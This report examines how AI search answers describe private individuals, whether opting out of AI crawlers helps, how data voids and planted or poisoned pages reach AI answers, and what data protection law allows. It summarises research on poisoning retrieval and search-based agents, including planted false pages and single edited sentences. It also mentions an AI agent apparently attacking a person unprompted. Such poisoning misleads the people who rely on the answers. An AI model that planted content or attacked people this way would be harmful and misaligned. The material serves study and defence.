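| The system altered an accurate source | An interviewer becomes the interviewee's wife | Rarely, because the system already had the right information |

According to Magnussen and Böhme, a model generated the false claim that Celina Euchner was married to the rapper Kontra K, whom she had only interviewed. Another page about her might have helped, but the error was in how the model connected two real people. Copilot falsely described Bernklau, a court reporter, as a child abuser. Opening more of his trial reports to crawlers could even have strengthened that association, which makes his case harder to square with the idea that openness protects people.

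AI systems can merge two people into one even when the sources are good. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of a "Senator Grundy" who supposedly served in the US Senate from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. These were two men, Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy, who served a century apart. The dates should have made the error obvious, and a lack of information about either man doesn't explain it. If two living consultants share a name, a personal site that gives a town, an employer and a photograph could be the only page that distinguishes them.

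A system can also go wrong by trusting a page unrelated to the person. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines an AI agent, built on Kimi-K2.6, that had to identify someone from a few biographical clues. One search returned a snippet from a crossword-solving site that mentioned someone South Sudanese. The agent took this as evidence and began searching for a South Sudanese economist. The task gave no name, but an agent researching Estwick could make the same mistake if her own site is closed to it and the best remaining match for her name is an unrelated page.

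Whether a closed personal page can explain an outdated AI answer depends on how well known the subject is. In December 2024, a model still described Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, although she had resigned in early 2023. Hundreds of news sites had reported her resignation, so a closed personal page can't be the reason for the error. But if Estwick stopped working for private clients last spring, her own site may be the only place that says so.

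There are no reliable figures for how common each kind of error is. Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents, along with data protection complaints and the research literature, and found very few documented cases about people. Many of those cases involved a complaint to a company or a regulator, which makes dramatic errors, such as false accusations of crime, more likely to be recorded. An answer that leaves out fifteen years of Estwick's work would probably never reach such a database, although an opt-out explains omissions more directly than it explains other errors.

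### An experiment with open and closed sites

None of these studies compares answers about the same people with their sites open and closed to AI crawlers. Ibrahim and Zaki came close by turning search off, but that removes every page at once, whereas an opt-out removes only one site. The brand audit counted citations without changing anything. A direct test would not be especially difficult, and its main parts can come from existing work.

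Researchers could recruit volunteers who have personal sites and modest coverage elsewhere, and save every page they could find about each person. They would then close a randomly chosen half of the sites to AI search and user-triggered fetches, leave the rest open, and swap the groups after two months. Random assignment is essential because people who choose to opt out may differ from those who don't, for example by having more enemies or better-known work. The swap lets researchers compare each person with themselves, and running both groups at once keeps them from mistaking the effect of a model update for an effect of the opt-out.

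The researchers would close a site by combining robots.txt, Google's Search Console switch and server blocks against user-triggered fetches. They would check the server logs for any known crawler that got through. They should discard answers from the first weeks of each period, while the search indexes update. This design cannot measure the effect on model memory. Measuring that would require training two models, as Fan and colleagues did, and asking both about people.

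Researchers should ask each system several questions about each volunteer, such as "Who is Nora Estwick?", "Is she reliable?" and "What does she charge?", and ask each question several times, because answers vary between attempts. Repeating questions is no substitute for recruiting more people, because ten answers about Estwick all depend on the same few pages. Researchers would learn much more from one answer about each of ten consultants.

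If 25% of answers contained a serious error when the site was closed and 15% did when it was open, a study with one answer per person and no swap would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fall were only from 20% to 15%, it would need about 900 in each group. Repeated questions and the swap would reduce these numbers. The queries would be cheap (Ibrahim and Zaki paid $163 for 2,010 prompts with search, or about eight cents each), so most of the budget would go on people to judge the answers.

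The judges would need to check answers against sources other than the subject's own site. Otherwise, answers based on that site would score well for repeating it, including any boasts. The researchers could compile a fact sheet for each person from degree records, company registers, contracts and court files, and ask both the subject and any known critics for evidence.

*Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) offers a way to score the answers. It breaks each biography into single claims and calculates precision, the share of those claims that the evidence supports, and recall, the share of all supported claims that the biography includes. If Estwick's fact sheet has 20 facts and an answer makes eight claims, six of them correct, the answer's precision is 75% and its recall is 30%. If opening her site leads to an answer with 12 claims, nine of them correct, precision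 stays at 75% but recall rises to 45%. The opt-out would have caused the answer to omit facts without making it less accurate.

That method would need to use a fact sheet written before anyone queries the systems. The framework instead builds its list of true claims from the biographies it is comparing, so it does not count a fact as missing if none of them mentions it. Estwick's degree could disappear from every answer without lowering any score.

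Precision and recall do not measure balance, so the judges would rate it separately after reading all the saved pages about a person. They might estimate how much of a fair summary should be about the complaint and compare that with how much of the answer is. The judges should not know whether the site was open, so citations should be removed before they see the answers, because a link to the subject's own site would reveal this. At least two judges should rate each answer, since people will disagree about fairness more than about dates.

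A cheaper version could run on an experimental search engine with a fixed collection of pages. Researchers would delete the subject's site from the collection, ask the same questions again and see which pages took its place. This would not show whether commercial crawlers obey an opt-out or how commercial systems rank pages. But researchers could also remove newspapers' sites, which is hard to do in a live experiment because editors are unlikely to let their papers be randomly assigned to block AI crawlers.

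## How planted and hostile pages reach AI answers

When a subject's own site is closed to AI crawlers, an AI system depends more on what other people have written, and some of those people want to change what it tells users. How much one of their pages affects an answer depends largely on how many other pages match the question.

### Names as data voids

A data void is a search query for which few relevant pages exist, so that one new page can dominate the results. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) credits Golebiewski and boyd with first describing the problem in conventional search engines. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people who searched for the town's name found false posts blaming left-wing groups, which had appeared before officials released any information.

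A town in the news soon gets accurate coverage, but most private people's names remain close to a void permanently. Few pages mention the name, so a new page has little competition, and probably nothing contradicts it. In the share model, one more hostile page raises Estwick's hostile share from 25% to 33%, but the politician's only from 16% to 18%.

A void is specific to a query, not a person, so a search for "Nora Estwick fraud" might return only the forum. Having a common name gives little protection, because few pages match once a user adds a town or an occupation. Even the politician has voids, such as for a question about a minor incident from his schooldays.

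Guerra and colleagues tested how easily a single page can fill a void on the live web. They invented 56 harmless topics, such as the colour of small aircraft at an air show, and published one false page on each. About 25 days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The false page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, while those on a new site that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Search engines probably regularly index the forum that carries the accusation against Estwick, so the 56% figure is the better guide to her case.

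Of the 149 answers that used a false page's content, only 27% expressed any doubt about it. Sceptical questions had no clear effect on whether the page appeared, but when its content was used, 41% of answers to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions. A manager who asks who Estwick is would therefore be less likely to see a warning than one whose question expresses doubt.

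False claims about recent events were the most likely to appear in AI answers, and conspiracy theories were the least likely. Guerra and colleagues suggest that AI systems respond more cautiously to loaded questions, but they did not test this. If the same pattern holds for false claims about people, the most exposed may be someone like a nurse or teacher who is suddenly in the news, when many users are asking about them and little reliable information exists.

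None of the invented topics was a person, so applying these results to names is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the questions always included the invented term or claim, just as someone asking about Estwick will type her name. But the study did not include well-covered topics for comparison, so it does not show how much safer the politician is.

### Germain's hot-dog test and its repetitions

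Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran the best-known test of a planted page in February 2026. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal site about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than a day later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Claude may have been more discerning or just slower to pick up the article.

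The systems must have found the article by searching. Despite Schneier's title, training can hardly explain the result, because developers do not train and release a new model overnight.

Germain's test differs from Estwick's situation in three ways. Germain controlled the page himself, so it was not a third party's attack. Google's data showed no earlier interest in the topic, so his page had no competition. The article also flattered him, and a system might be more careful with an accusation of fraud. If anything, the test is a warning about first-party pages, because the answers would probably have been more accurate if Germain's site had effectively blocked AI crawlers.

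He repeated the trick with an article about fictional traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host searched for the topic during an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, AI Overviews described two of the officers, giving their names and cities.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot-dog title with an article about a later contest, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, reporting on a falsehood can strengthen it in AI answers, at least for a time. The topic was also no longer a void by then, so Notopoulos's single page had to compete with other pages.

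The answers later changed. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews no longer named any journalist and, when pressed, mentioned a misinformation case. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of well-known technology reporters, and mentioned Germain's claim only to say it wasn't real. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had intervened. They may have, but the answers could also have changed because a search would by then have returned many articles explaining the hoax. A private person targeted by a false page can't expect similar news coverage to correct it.

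Google also changed its spam policy for Search, which now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them from results. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as a clarification that adds no new rules. The policy targets manipulation, such as hidden text and mass-produced pages, so one false accusation in an ordinary forum thread could easily fall outside it.

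### Planted content in the laboratory

Germain had no rivals at first, but several people may try to influence the same answer in different ways. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven known methods of planting false documents in a collection that an AI system searches. When only one party planted documents, the two most effective methods produced the intended wrong answer 87% and 84% of the time. When several parties promoted different wrong answers to the same question, those rates fell to 58% and 12%, and none of the other five methods exceeded 11%.

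Competition makes each party less likely to get its claim into the answer, but the answer may still be wrong because another false claim can get in instead. Competition also helps some subjects more than others. A politician's opponents and supporters might partly offset each other's pages, but only one person has a reason to write false pages about Estwick.

A hostile author can also sometimes add to an existing page instead of creating a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three such agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were ones that ordinary users can edit or add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages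 for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

The researchers then simulated a change to one of these pages by altering what the search returned to the agent, without changing the live web. Adding a single sentence that promoted an invented product or business could be enough to get it into the agent's report. When the search returned the altered page, between 30% and 53% of the reports mentioned the invented item, even when the agent received a full Reddit thread and the addition made up at most 4% of it. In another test of 460 questions about health supplements, changing one page led agents to recommend a fake compound about 10% of the time.

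Excluding all user-edited pages stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse, and automatic checks did not reliably detect the planted text. For questions about a person, the same exclusion would also remove honest accounts from former clients. Because the thread is open, Estwick can reply under the accusation, and an agent that retrieves the whole thread will read the reply too.

Laboratory success rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add documents directly to a fixed collection. On the live web, a crawler has to find the page, a search engine has to rank it above others, and a spam filter may remove it. Zhang and colleagues used real search results, but they could not test the full attack on commercial systems such as OpenAI's without planting false text where real users would find it. Guerra and colleagues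 ran their tests on the live web, and more than two thirds of their attempts failed even though each page had almost no competition.

### Who writes hostile pages

Some hostile pages belong to coordinated campaigns, such as the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit carried out the following month, found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported the false claims. The audit criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

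In the audit, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, almost always after narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that data voids explain these links better than a successful effort to influence the models' training. But the narrow questions also closely matched the Pravda stories, so similar wording may explain part of the effect. The audit used only 13 questions, and the models it tested are now old.

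More recent chatbots did fairly well on state propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six of them corrected false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim in that test, but a rumour about an individual, such as a water consultant, is unlikely to be fact-checked. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

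An ordinary grievance can reach AI answers without a campaign. Estwick's former client may sincerely feel cheated, exaggerate and post the same complaint in several places. The marketing agency Seer Interactive describes a similar case in its *GEO Experiment* (2026). In 2018 someone posted the same negative review of the agency on several sites, and on three of them it was the only review. Eight years later, the review was appearing in at least a third of AI answers about the agency. The phrase "high account manager turnover" appeared 67 times over three months of tracking. The agency believes that AI systems mistook the copies for independent confirmation. But the systems might have given a single detailed complaint the same prominence, since a question about a company's reputation invites both strengths and weaknesses.

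The reviewer may have been right. Wil Reynolds, the agency's chief executive, responds to the question of the review's accuracy with "Who cares", and gives a staff retention rate of 79.2%. If that is an annual figure, about a fifth of the staff leave each year. Reynolds says this is in line with the industry, but a client who lost two account managers in a row could still fairly call turnover high. The AI answers may have given the complaint too much weight without repeating anything false.

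Commercial self-promotion can harm rivals without attacking them. A competitor could publish a list of the best water consultants, put itself at the top and leave Estwick out. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product or service cited lists from companies that had ranked themselves first. Gizmodo describes a brand of cannabis gummies that got an AI system to call its products free of side effects. The usual harm to someone in Estwick's position is being left out of an answer, and she may never find out.

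Honest criticism can hurt a subject more than any of these, but an answer that reports it fairly is not distorted. The share model counts a truthful critic's page as hostile, so it can't distinguish fair criticism from distortion.

AI systems can't easily tell a truthful complaint from a malicious one either. The two may use nearly the same words, and the evidence that separates them, such as an invoice or a court file, is often not online. Intent is also a poor guide, because a furious client can be telling the truth, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh may have come from an AI agent that nobody instructed to write it.

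### Whether an accurate page helps

Opting out of AI crawling makes planted pages more dangerous only if an accurate page that AI systems could read would have weakened them. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) is the closest test. Makosiewicz, who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, built it a website and put 56 questions about it to eight AI products. He then added an official FAQ to the site denying various rumours, and published three false accounts of the company elsewhere that contradicted both the FAQ and one another. He then asked the same questions again.

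The two ChatGPT models cited the FAQ in 84% of their answers and repeated the planted claims in fewer than 7%. Gemini and Perplexity repeated them in 37% to 39%. Five of the eight products, including Copilot and Google's AI Mode, relied on a false article that looked like journalism over the company's own page. Claude appeared to read neither the official site nor the false accounts, and repeatedly said that the brand did not exist. A readable official page therefore did not guarantee an accurate answer, though systems that couldn't read it did not necessarily repeat the false claims.

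Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that nothing marked the Xarumei site as official. Xarumei had none of the links, reviews and citations that a real company builds up over years, so an AI system had no reason to trust its site over the other three sources. The article also counts 49 of the 56 questions as leading, such as one asking for a product's defect rate. The false pages answered such questions with names and numbers, while the FAQ mostly gave neither.

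The first objection is weaker for private people, because many of them have hardly more of an online record than Xarumei did. The second suggests that an accurate page may compete better if it contains specific facts that an AI system can use in an answer, such as "Forty projects since 2011, listed below with client contacts," rather than general assurances like "I take all feedback seriously."

Makosiewicz's test can't show how much the FAQ helped, because he published it at the same time as the false accounts, and nobody tested the models with the false accounts online but no FAQ. The ChatGPT models might not have repeated the false accounts even without the FAQ, since they had answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly using only the original website.

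Seer Interactive's attempt to correct how AI systems described it has a similar weakness. The agency published a post giving its retention rate, and Perplexity cited it the same day. Mentions of high turnover soon stopped, even in ChatGPT and AI Overviews, which had not yet cited the post, so something else may have caused at least part of the change. The agency had also started asking clients for reviews, and it had no similar company to compare itself with. Within months Perplexity had almost stopped citing the post, and it began again only after the agency published an updated version.

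There is thus no direct evidence that an accurate, readable page reduces the effect of a planted one. A researcher could test this by rerunning the Xarumei test with the same false accounts, opening the official page to AI systems in one round and closing it in another. The official page should give specific facts, and more of the questions should be neutral, like "Who is Nora Estwick?"

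## Whether letting crawlers in gives a fairer description

The usual advice to someone in Estwick's position is to let AI crawlers in. Search Engine Journal argues that a company that blocks training crawlers loses the "ability to tell its own story", because the model then has to rely on third-party data. But opening a site makes an answer fairer only if an AI system fetches the page, selects it from the other candidates, favors it where sources disagree, and reports it fairly.

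### Whether the system fetches the page

A crawler that is allowed into a site may still be unable to read it. Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026), in *AX is the New AEO*, ran AI agents on questions about 1,056 businesses. The researchers' own scoring tool rated half of the businesses' sites as easy for agents to read and half as hard. The agents met errors or bot walls about twice as often on the hard sites. Many AI crawlers also do not run JavaScript, the code that some sites use to load their text. If Estwick's site builder loads text this way, she could allow every crawler and many would still get a nearly empty page.

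Closing a site does not always keep AI systems out, because some user-triggered fetches, including OpenAI's and xAI's according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), ignore robots.txt. Openness matters more when the system has to find Estwick's site by searching. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US internet providers to the model behind ChatGPT 13 times and recorded which pages its searches returned. All 22,315 pages it cited were among them, so a page that the search can't return has almost no chance of being cited.

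### Whether it selects the page

In the same test, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. At equal rank, providers' own pages had 1.7 times the odds of a citation, while Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds. These odds are encouraging for Estwick, although a system can draw on a forum thread without citing it.

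Studies disagree about how much AI search relies on first-party pages. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a search-enabled GPT model to rank consumer products. For electronics in the United States, 92% of its sources were independent media or review sites. In the 2026 study of internet providers, 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's went to the providers' own sites.

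The type of question explains some of this. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) sorted the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Independent media supplied 59% to 86% of the AI systems' sources when users were comparing products, while brands' own sites supplied 52% to 68% when users were ready to buy. By analogy, an AI system would rely more on her site to answer "What does Nora Estwick charge?" and more on other people's pages to answer "Is Nora Estwick any good?", so the forum is a greater risk to her on the second question.

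The balance can also shift within a week, so advice based on last year's citation counts may already be wrong. Finder and colleagues cite tracking firms that saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fall by at least 86% within a week in August 2026. Over the same period, searches restricted to official sites rose from almost none to about a quarter of ChatGPT's background searches.

### Writing pages for AI answers

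Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that AI answers use them. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, reported that adding quotations, statistics and citations could make a page up to 40% more visible in answers, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues. That kind of test starts with a fixed set of sources, so it leaves out the selection of sources, which is where most pages are excluded.

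Chen and Koudas studied practices that GEO advisers recommend, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions. Across websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18% more citations, but the difference disappeared when they compared pages of the same website. Heavily cited sites use more FAQ blocks, so comparing pages across sites makes the blocks look more effective than they are.

Within a site, pages whose titles more closely matched users' questions did have more citations, about 14% more for each standard deviation of improvement in the match. "Nora Estwick, water consultant: fees and past projects" is therefore a better title than "Welcome". But the association was stronger for third-party pages than for brands' own pages, so a thread titled "Nora Estwick reviews" could get more citations too.

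Rewording the same facts more attractively seems to achieve little. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found no significant gain in ranking from GEO rewrites that kept the facts unchanged, and AI systems favoured well-known brands as much with web search as without it. Little-known subjects depend more on what other people publish about them. Among small software vendors, a second market that Chen and Koudas studied, the odds of ChatGPT naming a vendor were about 40 times higher when a cited third-party page named it. For large internet providers, the odds were about four times higher. These are associations, but they suggest that one more trade magazine interview could do more for Estwick than any amount of rewording.

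GEO advisers also often suggest adding a file called llms.txt. According to *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), the file briefly describes a site and links to plain-text versions of its main pages. It helps software read the site efficiently but sets no rules about what the software may do. Some agents read it, but Finder and colleagues cite a finding that only one in three of those then fetches a page it lists. There is no good evidence that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude routinely looks for the file when someone asks about a person. Estwick loses little by adding one, but she shouldn't expect it to change what the manager reads.

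### Whether it believes the page

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models favour. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to a different kind of source and measured how much the model's answer changed. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and favoured both over named individuals and social media users.

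If a model treats a personal site as an individual's word, it would believe the trade magazine over Estwick and trust her only slightly more than the forum. But the researchers did not test people's own websites, and a model might reasonably treat someone as an authority on their own career. Commercial systems may also behave differently.

Repeating a claim from a weak source could make the models prefer it to one from a stronger source, reversing their usual preference. That helps the former client if the accusation is on five forums. It might also help Estwick if a conference programme and a professional directory repeat the facts on her site, and she can arrange that honestly.

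### Whether it reports the page fairly

The best evidence that readable sites improve answers comes from the agents that Finder and colleagues ran. On easily readable sites, 78% of the finished answer came from the business's own pages, compared with 58% on other sites. When an agent hit a dead end on a site, it still answered about 99% of the time.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared answers from the same agent to the same question about the same business. Answers built only from the business's site got 48% of the requested facts right, compared with 34% for answers that used other sources or did not read the site. Most of the difference came from omissions. The site-only answers left out 29% of the facts and got 4% wrong, while the others left out 45% and got 6% wrong. The site-only answers were much more accurate about prices but barely more accurate about how to set up a product.

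There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to Estwick. The questions gave each business's web address, which steered the agents to its site, whereas "Who is Nora Estwick?" would not. When the researchers compared the two groups of businesses as a whole, rather than matched answers, accuracy differed by only two points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also work for the company that makes the scoring tool.

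More importantly, they took the correct answers from the businesses' own sites. This is sensible for a subscription price, but it means an answer repeating a company's exaggeration would count as accurate. The agents also gave businesses with readable sites a clear recommendation almost twice as often, 20% of the time compared with 11%. A business might welcome that, but it isn't evidence of fairness, because a readable website doesn't make the company behind it twice as good.

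When people describe themselves, they distort mainly by leaving things out. Estwick wrote her site to win clients, so she has very little reason to mention the contract that ended in a dispute. An AI system that treats her site as the official account would leave out the dispute too, and its description would seem more authoritative than hers.

The benefit of opening her site therefore depends on what people ask about her. She is the best source for her current fees, her qualifications and the town where she works, and clients would soon notice if she misstated her fees. She is a poor source on her own reliability. A fair answer would take her fees, qualifications and location from her site but attribute any claim about her reliability to her, as in "Estwick describes herself as". None of these studies tested how often AI systems make that distinction.

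### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Part of the argument for allowing crawlers is based on website traffic. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 large news publishers, including CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. They used archived robots.txt files to find when each publisher first refused an OpenAI crawler, then compared its change in visits with the change over the same period at publishers that had not refused one. For example, if visits fell 10% at publishers that blocked a crawler and 3% at those that did not, this method would attribute roughly seven percentage points of the decline to blocking.

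The first version of the paper, from December 2025, estimated the loss at 23%. The April 2026 version, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimated it at about 7%.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Publishers that blocked later | Publishers that blocked later or never |
| Measure | Monthly visits | Weekly visits, up to six weeks after blocking |
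| SimilarWeb (estimated total visits) | 23% fall | 7% fall |
| Semrush (estimated total visits) | Not used | 7% fall |
| Comscore (a panel of US households) | 14% fall | 6% fall |

PPC Land (2026) attributes the change to the different time windows and an updated method. The comparison group may also have mattered, because in the December version it shrank each time another publisher blocked crawlers, so the later estimates were based on fewer outlets. The April version's analysis also stopped at May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, to keep the launch from affecting the results.

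Even the smaller figure is uncertain. The Comscore panel matters most because it records people rather than bots, but its April estimate is compatible with a range from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. For publishers ranked 51st to 100th by traffic, the estimated loss was about 3% and could easily be due to chance. For those ranked 101st to 500th, the estimate was a gain. In the December version, visits to mid-sized news sites appeared to rise by about 60% after blocking, which is hard to believe and suggests the method can produce large errors in small samples.

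The proposed explanation is also doubtful. According to PPC Land, the researchers think that AI answers mentioned publishers that blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But a rule against GPTBot affects only future models and could hardly change ChatGPT's answers within six weeks. Rules against ChatGPT's user-triggered fetcher could work that fast, if the fetcher followed them. The researchers checked that publishers had not changed their rules for search engines at the same time, but that check would not reveal a new paywall or a smaller marketing budget.

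Whatever the true loss of traffic, it is weak evidence of how accurately AI systems represent people. If ChatGPT summarised the newspaper's article about Estwick perfectly, the manager might never visit the paper's site, while an alarming and false answer might send him there to check. The publishers in this study are also sources, not the people being described, so a fall in their visits does not show that AI systems described anyone less accurately.

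### Reasons to stay closed

For many people, the strongest reason to refuse is privacy. A consultant who works from home may have her address on her contact page, and deleting it does not undo a model's training on the page. Grok has given reporters the home addresses of people who were not public figures. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, staying hard to find matters much more than avoiding a thin or slightly wrong AI answer.

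Unpaid use matters more to people who earn a living from their writing. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI crawled 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. Tony Stubblebine of the publishing platform Medium, whom Bouchaud and Ramaciotti quote, complained in 2023 that AI companies had "leached value from writers". Estwick, by contrast, doesn't sell her biography, and an accurate answer that wins her a client is worth more to her than a visit.

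Crawling also costs site owners money. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites a report from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that AI crawlers disproportionately request pages that few people read. Wikimedia's regional servers do not keep copies of these pages, so each request goes to a main data centre. The expense is serious for an encyclopedia but trivial for a four-page personal site.

Refusing AI crawlers can give a large publisher bargaining power. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that some publishers may accept a short-term loss of traffic to get better licensing terms later. No AI company is going to negotiate for one person's biography, so this reason hardly applies to individuals acting alone.

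Some may also object on principle that people should not have to hand over data to avoid being misdescribed. This is a good reason not to blame the person who is misdescribed. A newspaper that prints a falsehood about someone cannot excuse itself by pointing out that they declined an interview, and an AI company that publishes one about Estwick is in a similar position. The objection settles who is responsible for the error, but not what Estwick should do this week while the manager is deciding. She can reasonably believe that she owes the AI companies nothing and still open a page to crawlers because it may help her.

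### Four policies for one consultant

The table compares what Estwick could do, assuming that her site stays in ordinary search results and that training and search crawlers obey her.

| Policy | Model memory | Retrieved answers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open | Future models may learn from every page | A search can return any page, including her fees and projects | Weakest, because she cannot withdraw what a model has learned |
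| Training closed, search open | Future models learn about her only from other sites and copies | Same as all open in most systems, though Gemini may leave her site out | Better, because deleted pages drop out as indexes refresh |
| All closed | Same as with training closed | Mostly other people's pages, unless a user-triggered fetch ignores her refusal | Strongest, though copies elsewhere remain |
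| All closed except one factual profile | Future models may learn the profile | A search can return the profile, but nothing else from her site | Strong, because she chooses each fact she exposes |

Closing the site to training probably does her little harm. Models are bad at retaining arbitrary facts that appear only once in their training data, so a future model might not retain her degree or her fees even if she left everything open. An open page has the best chance of helping her through search. For a consultant who wants clients and has nothing sensitive on her site, closing training and leaving search open is the most sensible choice. Site owners who distinguish between the two already lean this way. Among the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues checked, none refused an AI search crawler while leaving every training crawler open.

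The single profile suits someone who values privacy more but fears confusion with a namesake or an out-of-date description. It should give her full name, town, occupation, qualifications and dates of work, and the date it was last updated. Because systems favour pages that match the question, it should also include her fees if she wants AI answers to get them right. She could make her self-description less distorted by mentioning the disputed contract and linking to any document that shows how it ended. An employer could do something similar by blocking AI crawlers from most of its site except the folder of staff profiles.

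A politician with fifty pages about him would notice little difference between the four policies.

### One outlet's refusal and the people it covers

The newspaper that quoted Estwick may have good reasons to block AI crawlers. It sells subscriptions, gets few visitors in return for the pages it supplies, and may hope to license its articles to AI companies. Its editor has no particular reason to consider what an AI system will say about a consultant in an old article on a pumping station. Some of the harm from blocking crawlers falls on Estwick, who has no say in the decision.

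The harm from each closure also grows as more outlets block crawlers. In the share model, with her own site open, the hostile share of Estwick's pages rises from 25% to 29% when the first of four outlets closes to crawlers, and from 40% to 50% when the last one does. No single editor causes the share to double, and each could truthfully say that the other outlets were still open or had already closed.

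*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models the pages open to crawlers as a shared resource, like a fishery. AI search engines take value from pages without sending visitors back, which reduces the money for new writing and gives publishers a reason to opt out. In the model, the volume and average quality of open pages fall, and the supply collapses if extraction exceeds a certain rate. A single far-sighted search engine would stay below that rate, but competition pushes engines towards it because each one gains by taking more while all share the damage. These results follow mathematically from assumptions about how publishers behave, and they don't show how close the real web is to collapse.

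Many refusals may involve little deliberation. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examined about 200,000 sites and found that nearly two thirds of those blocking Google-Extended did so through a Cloudflare setting that blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click. An outlet that wants to keep its archive out of training could still allow search crawlers, which would keep its reporting available for answers about the people it covers.

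If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers, Estwick cannot make up for it by allowing them on her own site. She can supply the same dates and project names, but the article was useful to the manager because someone other than Estwick had written it.

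## Correction and liability under existing law

An AI answer about Estwick could go wrong in three ways that the law treats differently. The chatbot might invent a fraud conviction. It might repeat a false claim from the forum thread, such as that she billed a client for a survey she never carried out. Or it might say only true things but spend half the answer on one complaint and a single line on her forty completed projects. Estwick could turn to data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, or to defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation.

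### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that use information about an identifiable person to keep it accurate. The person can demand that they correct inaccurate information (rectification) and, in some circumstances, delete it (erasure, often called the "right to be forgotten"). Erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so it doesn't entitle Estwick to remove honest criticism.

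In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) examine these rights through an incident involving Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford. A clickbait site quoted him in an article about whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. Binns did not recall speaking to the site, which also described him as a professor at Cambridge. He and Edwards, a law professor, assume that a language model wrote the quotation, though they have no proof.

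The site would be a poor target for a legal claim. Its owners could be abroad, hard to identify and short of money, and an order against them would not stop the model from producing the same quotation for other users. Binns and Edwards therefore ask what Binns could demand from the model's developer. They prefer data protection law to libel because Binns mainly wants the error to stop and because a regulator can enforce his rights without an expensive lawsuit.

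### Whether a model contains information about a person

A developer might reply that its model contains only numbers, so there is no personal information to correct. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similar view in a 2024 discussion paper. The commissioner argued that models split names into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller", that training turns text into abstract mathematical values, and that the links between fragments reflect patterns of language rather than facts about someone called Mia Müller.

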